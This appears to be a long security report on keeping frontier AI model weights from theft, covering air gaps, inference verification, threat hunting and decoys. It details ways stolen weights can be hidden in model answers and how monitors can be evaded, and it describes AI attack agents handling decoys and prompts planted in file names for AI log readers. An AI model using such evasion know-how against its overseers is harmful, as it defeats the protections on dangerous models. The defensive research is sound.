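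They tested this properly on two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller one, Qwen2-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired with further training, it scored 54.9. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, about what guessing would get, so the model's knowledge had survived compression. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, but the original uses 16 bits per parameter, so it is closer to fourteenfold. The difference would add about two days to the theft in the table.

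Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score dropped 22 points, from 70.5 to 48.5. The researchers used only a twentieth as much data to repair it, so the drop may be due more to the limited repair than to the model's size. At 3 bits it lost 5 points, and an existing compression method did just as well.

The most alarming figure is for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, which the paper suggests could be compressed 160-fold. The researchers measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals, and lacked the computing resources to test whether the model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, but the researchers didn't compress a frontier model or check whether a compressed model could still do long and difficult tasks.

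The factor of 16 may also be too high because companies commonly run models that they have already compressed by a factor of two or four. If the 2 terabytes in the table are weights at 8 bits each, then compressing them to 1.15 bits saves only a factor of seven, and the theft takes about 29 days. However, a state that has stolen a frontier model can do far more repair training than these researchers could. A developer choosing a cap should probably assume that sixteenfold compression works, since being wrong would only make its network somewhat slower than necessary, while it may lose the model if it wrongly assumes the opposite.

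Brown and colleagues trained a model so that its weights looked more random, but this made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They also tried changing the weights at regular intervals in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. A thief can undo much of this with standard linear algebra. In their test, the researchers quickly recovered a usable single layer, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder. The defense they favor most is a hidden watermark, which can identify a stolen copy afterward but does not slow the theft.

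### Weight enclaves and air gaps

The strictest measure at this stage is an air gap, which means keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. The most detailed public plan is a draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but, according to the draft, don't necessarily endorse all of it.

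The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars and a state's infrastructure. The model to be protected could automate AI research, so a company might value it more for its own use than for selling to customers.

The design puts the machines that train, run or study the protected models in weight enclaves inside a larger isolated network. The enclaves run only tested and signed code, and nobody may program interactively there, so researchers must submit their code and wait for approval before it runs. Staff do the rest of their work in the larger network, where AI models can also run experiments with less supervision in confined environments. Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave. To steal the weights over the network, a thief would have to get them past that cap and then across the air gap around the larger network.

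Each enclave has to fit in one building. To move more data between enclaves than the cap allows, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. Many companies train large models across several sites that exchange data constantly, and the draft concedes that such training may become impossible. It suggests synchronizing the sites once a day by courier, but calls this idea speculative.

The buildings follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two cleared staff must always be present. The racks that hold protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, because electronics give off faint signals that a state might be able to read from outside. The draft also requires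 two people to authorize each operation on the weights, and suggests splitting a cryptographic secret between them so that neither can act alone.

Most of this work has to start years ahead, so the first version of the standard covers only the items with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves many ordinary controls for later. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target.

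Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they haven't solved:

- A private company can't investigate its staff as a government can, and may need the government's help to keep spies out. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it monitors employees.
- Training data can carry hidden attacks into the isolated network. The draft requires screening but admits that the best available methods don't stop sophisticated attackers.
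- Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a state.
- Suitable accelerators may not be available in time.
- Nobody has yet chosen the actual bandwidth limits.
- A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and it is unclear how much such a certificate is worth.

The bandwidth cap also depends on the protected models being much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. The draft suggests ways to keep that output small, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or letting only a high-level research plan out and having weaker models carry it out. But the public can't reach anything on the isolated network, so a company that sells access to the same model must keep other copies elsewhere, and a sensible thief will target those. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a company could keep running models for customers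 at this level of security at all.

A cap also doesn't slow the theft of short secrets, such as research methods that take up, in her words, only "a couple lines of code." *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, suggests protecting the most valuable of these with isolated facilities, closer vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. Some of these measures would take years to prepare.

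### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has a narrower scope, a data center meant to reach SL5 that only runs already trained models, which is called inference. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. If the line that brings in a question can't send anything back, a thief can't use it to take out weights. The answers still have to leave by some path, so the design also relies on formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that the critical components do exactly what their designers intended.

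RAND says organizations could build such a center today with proven technologies. This sounds more optimistic than the Task Force, which isn't sure that suitable chips will exist in time. The difference is probably due in part to their different goals. A center that runs one finished model can freeze its software, so engineers can spend a long time proving a small, fixed system correct, while a research lab rewrites its code every day.

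The frozen software would also keep most companies from using the design for their main business. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints, and recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so how well such a center would perform is still unknown.

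### The cost in research speed

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and that egress limits were a step toward this. According to its roadmap, the company started a project in April 2026 to build a mock research environment under extreme security. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that the same people could first work on a long list of smaller security improvements. It also reported that, after initial discussions, it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

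By October, Anthropic had a prototype. Staff had rebuilt versions of the company's main workflows in isolated environments and run real types of work in them to see how much this would slow research. They had also studied which systems would take longest to change. The company was starting to put some of the controls into normal use and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

This is progress, but it doesn't settle whether a competitive company can work this way. The most useful evidence would be how much isolation reduced productivity, which Anthropic hasn't published. The prototype also left physical security largely aside, and an environment cut off from the internet can still be vulnerable to a technician with physical access to its hardware. Anthropic has since added goals for the physical security of its data centers, as it builds more of its own. It plans to start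 by running finished models in isolation, which RAND's design suggests is easier than developing the next model that way. Developing a model in isolation would disrupt researchers far more.

Some of the disruption is to how and where people work. Thiergart thought that the strict separation of information used in government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center. The draft standard tries to avoid the need to move by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the isolated network if they meet the same building rules. That brings back the long-distance links, and the draft leaves open whether anyone can secure them.

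A second Anthropic project, "inference verification," is meant to detect tampering but may also help slow theft. It checks that the answers leaving the company's servers come from a particular set of weights. A thief who hides stolen data in the model's answers has to change those answers, and Brown and colleagues cite research on using this kind of check to make such hiding harder. The less data the thief can fit into each answer, the longer the theft takes. If the check runs efficiently, customers won't notice any loss of speed. Anthropic had a prototype running on its production systems by October.

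### What the NSA's warning means for encrypted links

Many of these measures depend on encryption, so the National Security Agency's December 2026 warning about undisclosed discoveries is relevant to them. The NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," and that the new guidance doesn't say anyone has broken the older methods. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too recommended moving quickly.

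The details are secret. The best public hint comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as advising people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected. Computers typically use these two methods to agree on a secret key at the start of a connection, then encrypt the data with a different, faster method. If Prince is right, the weak point is the key agreement.

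An AI developer's own legitimate transfers can expose its weights. When a company sends a new model between data centers over an encrypted link, the whole file goes out quickly because the transfer is authorized and egress limits don't restrict it. Someone who taps the cable can record the file, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If they eventually work out the key, they will have the weights without ever having entered the company's network, where they might have been detected. Models age fast, so a copy that becomes readable in five years may have little commercial value, but it could still help someone make a weapon if the model was capable of that.

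The draft SL5 standard has staff carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, so that nobody can record the data from a cable. Other traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. This protects the traffic if one manufacturer makes a mistake, but if both devices use the same encryption method, a flaw in its mathematics would affect both. Developers should therefore buy devices that use different methods.

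The other concern is signatures, because the NSA's guidance covers some methods that are widely used to sign software. An attacker who could forge a signature could get around the rule that only signed code may run near the weights. For example, an accelerator that accepts any firmware with the manufacturer's signature would accept the attacker's firmware. Replacing a signing method in software is tedious, but the keys built into a chip at the factory may be impossible to change. The NSA warns that organizations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace the hardware.

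Switching to the new methods is right, though their security isn't certain either. A few days before the warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the post-quantum standards use. It said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. The NSA left those standards unchanged. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organizations should judge their readiness by how easily they can swap one algorithm for another. A developer ordering accelerators now for a data center that opens in 2028 would have to require that ability in the contract.

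## Threat hunting: finding intruders inside the network

Slowing a theft only helps if someone notices it before it ends. Alarms, including those set off by decoys, catch some intruders. But a careful intruder logs in with a real employee's credentials and uses the administrators' own tools, so no alarm goes off. Threat hunters assume that such an intruder is already inside and search the company's systems for traces.

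### One hunt, from baseline to repair

Suppose a developer keeps a model on a small group of servers that answer customers' requests. The company and the intruder are invented, but the technique is real.

To learn what is normal, the hunters first spend several weeks recording which programs read the weight files, who logs in, which other machines the servers contact and how much data they send. The resulting baseline is short: one program loads the weights when a server starts, requests come in, text goes out, and a backup runs every night at two. An intruder who was active during those weeks will look like part of the routine, so the hunters check the baseline against the engineers' account of what the servers should be doing.

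Next the hunters need a hypothesis specific enough that they could disprove it from the logs. "Someone is in the network" is too vague. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who attack the virtualization layer, the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. From there they can copy a virtual computer's whole disk without logging in to it, so security software installed on that computer doesn't record the copying. A testable hypothesis is that someone has copied the weights this way. If so, the virtualization layer's log should contain a copy command, and the storage log should show a very large read that no backup explains.

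Threat hunters list every disk copy from the past year, count the copies by account, and start with the accounts that made the fewest. The backup account made 365 copies. A maintenance account made one, on a Saturday, and the storage log shows a two-terabyte read in the same hour.

The activity might still be an engineer testing the backups. The hunters check the maintenance schedule, where the account logged in from and what the destination machine has sent since. They don't ask in the company chat, because the intruder may be reading it. Suppose the login came through a remote-access device that no employee was using that day, and the destination machine has sent 10 gigabytes a day to an unfamiliar address for four days.

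Locking the account immediately would alert an intruder who has other ways in, and who could then switch to one of them and erase the evidence. Responders usually prefer to find every account and machine the intruder controls and cut them all off at once. But the thief can keep copying the weights while they search. A thief who has compressed this model sixteenfold needs 12.5 days to take it at 10 gigabytes a day, so each day of watching loses another 8 percent, and about a third has already gone. The hunters might quietly lower the egress limit, which the intruder could mistake for a busy network. They might also allow themselves one day to find the other accounts, then cut off access even if they may have missed some.

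Afterward, engineers replace the remote-access device and remove the maintenance account's permission to copy disks. The hunters write a rule that raises an alarm whenever anything except the nightly backup copies a disk that holds weights.

This hunt completed one full cycle of Lee's active defense. In Recorded Future's *Threat Intelligence in an Active Cyber Defense (Part 2)*, a 2015 article, Lee explains how each phase feeds the next. The hunters began by taking intelligence from the Mandiant report and asking whether it applied to them. Lee counts something as a threat only if an attacker has the capability, intent and opportunity to do damage, so a developer whose servers use no virtualization could have skipped this hunt. Recording the baseline and searching the logs were part of the monitoring phase, and tracing and evicting the intruder were part of incident response. In Lee's last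 phase, analysts work with the people who design the network, as they did here on the account and the device. What they learned about the intruder then becomes intelligence for the next hunt.

### Why research clusters are harder to search

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) names two advantages that defenders of weights have over other defenders. The files are very large, and the machines that run the model do predictable work, mostly multiplying matrices and sending text. The thief's main advantage is that customers expect to call the model an enormous number of times a day, so there is plenty of traffic to hide in.

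Work on a research cluster is much less predictable. Researchers run new code every day, start jobs at odd hours and copy checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) from place to place. Rinberg and colleagues give two examples of how weights could leak from such a cluster. A dishonest developer could use valid credentials to send a full checkpoint to outside cloud storage, or a training job could save weights in a folder that everyone on the cluster can read. In the logs, the upload may look like a backup, and the training job may look like any other job.

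Because the weight files are so large, hunters can still look for unusually big transfers, since few legitimate tasks, even on a research cluster, send terabytes out of the company. To catch subtler activity, the developer first has to make the cluster more predictable, for example by allowing checkpoints in only one storage system and requiring every job to have a named owner. Researchers will find some of these rules annoying, but without them the hunters will spend most of their time investigating colleagues' experiments.

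### How long intruders go unnoticed

In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run, lasted 393 days on average.

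The overall median is a poor guide for a company guarding weights because it includes extortionists, who want their victims to know about them. Attackers announced the break-in in 14 percent of all cases. A median of 122 days means a detection chance of about 0.6 percent a day, and at that rate the thief in the example above would finish copying the weights about 93 percent of the time. A developer that hunts on its weight servers should do better than the average victim of espionage, and a spy may need weeks to reach the weights, which gives the developer more time to detect the intrusion before copying starts.

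But Mandiant can count an intrusion only after someone has discovered it, and it counts only its own investigations. A spy who has been inside a company unnoticed for three years doesn't affect the median. This also makes the trend hard to interpret. Mandiant links the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, but the median would also rise if defenders got better at finding old intrusions. Victims did find the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent.

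In Mandiant's announcement of *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) warns that many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If they discover an intruder who arrived a year ago, they can't tell how the person got in or what they took. The search through a year of disk copies would have been impossible with that limit. Kutscher also estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. A company that installs every patch on the day it comes out is still exposed for that week, and hunting is one of the few ways to find whoever got in.

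### Checking that answers come from the model

A thief who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers is harder to find, because every connection is legitimate and each answer reads normally. Defenders can search for this kind of theft with inference verification, in which they rerun a request on a trusted machine and check whether the model would have given that answer.

This works because the randomness in a model's answers is repeatable. For each token, the model scores every candidate. In one common method, the server then adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same numbers. Someone who knows the request, the weights and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen.

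Rinberg and colleagues propose the following design:

1. A gateway between the servers and the customers logs each request, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and runs the finished answers through a trusted copy of the model.
3. It compares the tokens, and security staff investigate differences that normal variation can't explain.

The verification server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which makes checking an answer about three to ten times as efficient as generating it. The server also needs to check only a small share of the answers. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

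But a rerun doesn't always match the original output, even when nobody has tampered with it. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with things like how many requests the server is handling at once. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same request, run 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 percent of tokens could change in this way, and a thief can hide data in those tokens.

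To find out how much data a thief could still send, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. The thief can send nothing where it accepts only one token, and one bit where it accepts two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the thief could send less than 0.5 percent of the data that could otherwise have been sent, while the verifier wrongly flagged about 0.01 percent of legitimate tokens. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

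The bound generously assumes that the thief makes perfect use of every ambiguous token. But it holds only if the defender prevents the thief from altering the log, predicting which answers the verifier will check, sending signals through the timing of answers, or controlling the seed. A thief who controlled the seed could try different ones until the honest model happened to produce the word they wanted, and the rerun would match perfectly.

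### Adding up weak evidence

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one flagged token. A company that checks 100,000 such answers a day would falsely flag nearly 5,000 of them. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer a solution that works like a running bet. (Warr works at Anthropic and also contributed to the 2025 paper.) The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

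new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain, and 0 otherwise. The rate of such mismatches in honest traffic is q, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose q is 10 percent and λ is 2. Each suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 2.8, and each clean one by 0.8. In honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the expected score stays the same. If a thief raises the share of suspicious answers to 40 percent, the score will typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

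The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that score, however long monitoring continues. Allowing the same chance for an error in estimating q brings the total chance of any false alarm to at most 1 percent. The actual system averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a suspicious mismatch.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught every thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token in the 2025 paper's most dangerous category missed all of these thieves and flagged nearly every stretch of honest traffic.

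A thief who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The results then varied a great deal by model:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They produced more mismatches without any tampering, which gives an intruder more to hide among, though Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show whether the design is the cause.

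Thefts that go undetected are still slow. In the compression study, the thief's accounts received about 6 gigabytes of text a day, of which 600 megabytes could be stolen data. Six gigabytes is 1.5 billion tokens at about four bytes each. If each token hid only 0.03 bits, that text would carry roughly 6 megabytes of stolen data a day, and a theft that took 188 days at 600 megabytes a day would take more than 50 years. But at the same 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key, so a developer should keep such keys off the servers that answer customers.

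*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the remaining hiding places are avoidable. Cankaya, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that reruns matched to the last bit when they used the same hardware model, the same software and the same number of requests processed together. The only exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. A server would need to log only one extra number per step, and any mismatch would then be evidence of a fault or tampering. However, the experiments used standard software on rented chips, and a frontier company's own system may be more complicated. The extra number would also have to come from a source that the intruder can't falsify.

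While building its own prototype of inference verification, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic so that a receiving system can tell whether the tokens were changed on the way. This has caught one fault, which was extremely rare and harmless. The rerun is still needed because signing alone wouldn't expose a compromised server that changes an answer before signing it. Anthropic has not published how much traffic the prototype checks or how small a leak it can detect. Reruns also reveal ordinary software bugs, which may help justify the expense. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that an auditor could use verification to confirm that a company is running the same model that outsiders evaluated.

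### "Eyes on everything"

Inference verification covers the servers that answer customers. For its internal work, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs. It calls this plan "eyes on everything" and has set a target date of January 1, 2027. The AI is to look for outside threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, including Anthropic's own models, which the company counts as insiders. The plan covers theft, sabotage, and secret manipulation of a model's training.

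A complete record would help most on research clusters, where hunters can rarely tell from a single log whether a large copy is legitimate. It would show them in one place that a checkpoint left the cluster, which job sent it, who started the job and whether anyone had reviewed the code. Monitoring is still far from complete. In August, Anthropic was checking only a fraction of a percent of some kinds of agent activity.

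The plan depends on AI because no company could hire enough analysts to read such records. The evidence that AI can do this is mixed. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona (2026) had AI agents look for malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarizes the result by saying that frontier models "fail badly at unsupervised threat hunting." That result dates from the spring of 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, told SecurityBrief that it reaches 95 percent accuracy in customers' networks by giving the models additional tools and information. Simbian sells this service, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

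AI seems more dependable in a supporting role. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) recommends using AI for the first steps of an investigation and leaving difficult cases to analysts. In its tests, a simple AI workflow gathered the relevant log entries and reached verdicts on basic attacks, although its behavior with the same prompt varied by model. Even this would ease the shortage of analysts, who spend much of their time collecting context for alerts that turn out to be harmless.

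No one has sufficiently tested how well AI detects an intruder who knows it is reading the logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) lists this gap among its limitations. Such an intruder might give a file a name that contains instructions to the AI, or spread the theft over many steps that each look routine. Until there is better evidence, human analysts should keep hunting for intruders on the weight servers, where there is little enough activity for a small team to understand.

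### False alarms, staff and the logs themselves

False alarms do the most harm when they concern people. Suppose a company has one spy among 3,000 employees, and its software flags the spy along with 1 percent of everyone else. About 30 innocent people are now suspects. If the company questions them all, it will lose goodwill and perhaps some of its best researchers, but if it learns to ignore the flags, it will miss the spy. Combining data sources reduces false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which tests AI on 51 days of simulated company records, cites research in which systems that compared email, server and network activity raised far fewer false alarms than systems that looked at one source. Its own results also support this.

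A developer can also intrude less on its staff by monitoring the weights more closely than the people. It can log every access to the weights and look into a person's other activity only if an access has no good explanation. For customers, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking closer only when a count passes a set limit. The same method could work for employees. It wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to being monitored at all, but the North Korean cases show that a company can't rely on background checks alone. The people who run the monitoring are insiders too, so someone outside their team should review their searches.

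The most serious objection to central logging is that it creates a new target. An intruder who can read the logs learns where the weights are, who can reach them and what the hunters have noticed. Complete records of AI development would also contain the company's research methods, which are short enough to steal without exceeding an egress limit. An intruder with write access to the logs can also remove their own traces.

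Protecting logs from changes is the easier part. Mandiant advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately, before an intruder can delete them from the original machine, and to raise an alarm if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. Rinberg and colleagues would also have the logging device compute a short fingerprint of each record and sign it. Other systems would keep copies of the fingerprints, so an intruder who wanted to alter old records would have to break into all of them.

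Fingerprints don't stop anyone from reading the records, and the company can't leave out the sensitive parts, because an AI that looks for sabotage has to see the code. It is probably best to put the logs and the AI that reads them on an isolated network and let only brief alerts out. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this for their verification server. If the server can send nothing except its verdicts, even an intruder who takes it over can get data out only very slowly.

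## Deception: decoys, false weights and traceable copies

No legitimate user needs a decoy, so threat hunters can skip most of the work of deciding whether activity involving one is innocent. A login with a key that belongs to nobody, for example, has few harmless explanations.

### Kinds of decoy

The simplest decoy is a false credential, such as a key that grants no access, left in a configuration file or a script. An intruder who finds it can't tell whether it works without trying it, and the attempt raises an alarm. If engineers leave a different key in each place, they can also tell from the key used which file the intruder read, and probably on which machine.

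A false server imitates a real one. It might be a storage machine named like those that hold weights, for example. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) distinguishes simple decoys, which catch intruders who are still exploring, from honeypots, which are elaborate enough to hold an intruder's attention. A simple decoy shows only that someone is looking around, while a honeypot lets analysts watch the intruder's tools and methods. But a honeypot takes far more work, and an intruder who breaks out of it has a foothold inside the network. Researchers hoped language models could make false servers realistic with less risk by improvising the servers' replies. Bridges (2025) surveyed these attempts in *SoK* and found only incremental progress in real deployments.

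False weight files are specific to AI developers. Someone who starts reading one is probably after the weights, so the defender learns what the intruder came for. The file can also cost the thief days or weeks of pointless smuggling. But random numbers lack the patterns that training leaves in weights, and a careful thief could check a small sample. A relabeled copy of a model that anyone can download would pass that check, and the developer loses nothing if it gets out. (Decoy files that send signals from the thief's own computer raise legal questions.)

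A developer can also hide a mark in its real weights. The mark raises no alarm, but it can identify a stolen copy later.

### What an alarm is worth

How seriously a company should take an alarm from its decoys depends on how often its own people and programs set them off by accident. If the decoys catch a real intruder once in ten years and produce f false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are real is 0.1 / (0.1 + f).

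| False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10 a month | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 a month | about 1 in 120 |
| 1 a year | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in ten years | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a hundred years | 10 in 11 |

Analysts will stop taking alarms seriously if they get ten false ones a month. With one false alarm a year and one real alarm a decade, ten out of eleven are still false, but the company can easily investigate every one.

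Two alarms close together are much stronger evidence of an intruder than one. Suppose false alarms come at random once a year, an intruder sets off a decoy once every ten years, and half of those intruders set off another within a day. Two false alarms will then fall within a day of each other about once in 365 years, while an intruder will cause such a pair about once in 20 years, so about 95 percent of pairs are real. The calculation fails if a single harmless cause can set off several decoys, as when a new backup program reads every file in a folder.

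### Professional hackers against decoys

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes the Tularosa Study, which tested decoys on more than 130 professional red-teamers, who break into networks so that the owners can fix them. Each participant worked alone, with the same laptop and tools, on a copy of the same test network of 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys. On each kind of network, the researchers told some participants, but not others, that there might be deception, which made four groups in all.

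Every red-teamer who faced decoys set one off before exploiting a real machine. Successful uses of EternalBlue, their most common attack, fell by 65 percent, and failed ones doubled. But half the machines in these networks were decoys, and they drew 52 percent of the commands aimed at individual machines, about what random targeting would produce. The red-teamers apparently couldn't tell decoys from real machines, but they weren't especially drawn to decoys. A developer with 20 decoys among 10,000 machines should expect a much smaller effect. An intruder who tries 50 of those machines at random has only about a 10 percent chance of hitting a decoy.

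The warning made the decoys more effective. Participants warned of possible deception attacked twice as many decoys as those who weren't, and misidentified 45 percent more machines. Only 25 percent of the warned participants tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 53 percent in the group with neither decoys nor a warning. This matters for weights because a careful thief relies on stolen credentials. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that red-teamers who believed in the deception were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

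In an earlier case study, a team of three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. In the first attack, they didn't know about the decoys and aimed 83 percent of their exploits at them, though decoys made up only 19 percent of the machines. When attacks failed, they blamed their typing or their tools. For the third attack, the researchers announced decoys but installed none, and the team confidently identified some real machines as decoys. Before the fourth, the team received the decoy system's user guide. They avoided setting off alarms, but only by resorting to slower, older methods.

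Tularosa's participants had two days, and no defenders were working against them. Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit probably made many of them more aggressive or less cautious than usual. A spy with a year to work can try fewer machines. The participants were also Americans doing legal work, and nobody knows how closely foreign intelligence officers resemble them.

### Trials in British organizations

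Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried decoys in ordinary organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 121 organizations and 14 suppliers took part. Briefly's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* says they ran ten product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment. The NCSC found that decoys could give defenders a view into many systems, including old or unusual ones, and saw a strong case for wider use.

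Results were not always easy to measure in the NCSC's trials, so the trials are better evidence about running decoys than about how many intruders they catch. The NCSC warned that badly configured tools may miss threats and "lead to a false sense of security, or worse, create openings for attackers," according to Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right*. *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025) reports that most organizations preferred to keep their decoys secret, despite evidence that public knowledge of them can disrupt attackers. The Tularosa study also suggests that knowing about decoys can disrupt attackers.

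### AI attackers

An AI agent with a clear goal may never explore enough to find a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock service that leaked a real key and placed decoys beside the leak. A small AI model ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, running 20 sessions of another small model against each. The model exported the records in every session when the leak was open, and in none when the leak was closed or a false key replaced the real one. In 19 of the 20 sessions with the false key, the model used it and lost its access. The false key therefore gave no more protection than closing the leak, but it did identify the attacker. With only 20 sessions, the true success rate against the closed leak could be as high as 16 percent, and the models were far weaker than those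 a state could use.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested stronger attackers in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). They had an AI model read a web application's source code and plan false pages and credentials for it. Once a client used one of these, or attacked a spot marked as risky in the plan, a router sent all of that client's later requests to a "shadow," an isolated copy of the application containing a false secret. The table shows how many of the real applications the attackers compromised.

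| Attacker and targets | No defense | Decoys and shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 targets used to design the defense | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 targets | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new targets | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. In about half of its runs against the decoys, its attack worked only on the shadow. It sometimes reported a planted secret as real in the same document where it labeled another item a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

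Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the same clients instead. Given Ghifiardi's result, blocking might have protected the real applications about as well. The router's task was also easy, because all the attacker's requests came through one known entry point. An attacker who keeps changing addresses would look like a new client after each change.

AI attackers can also learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19 percent when they did not. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that an AI agent can reconsider a suspicious machine where a fixed script would carry on, though the agent still uses some of its limited resources on decoys.

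The most awkward result for an AI developer came from one of Ghifiardi's runs, in which a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but preferred a false one it came across, and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. A company that runs thousands of agents on its research clusters could easily end up in the top row of the table of false alarms.

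### Setting up decoys around the weights

Most of the following steps come from these results, and the rest from the arithmetic of false alarms.

1. Close the real holes first. A decoy next to a leaked key will probably catch nobody.
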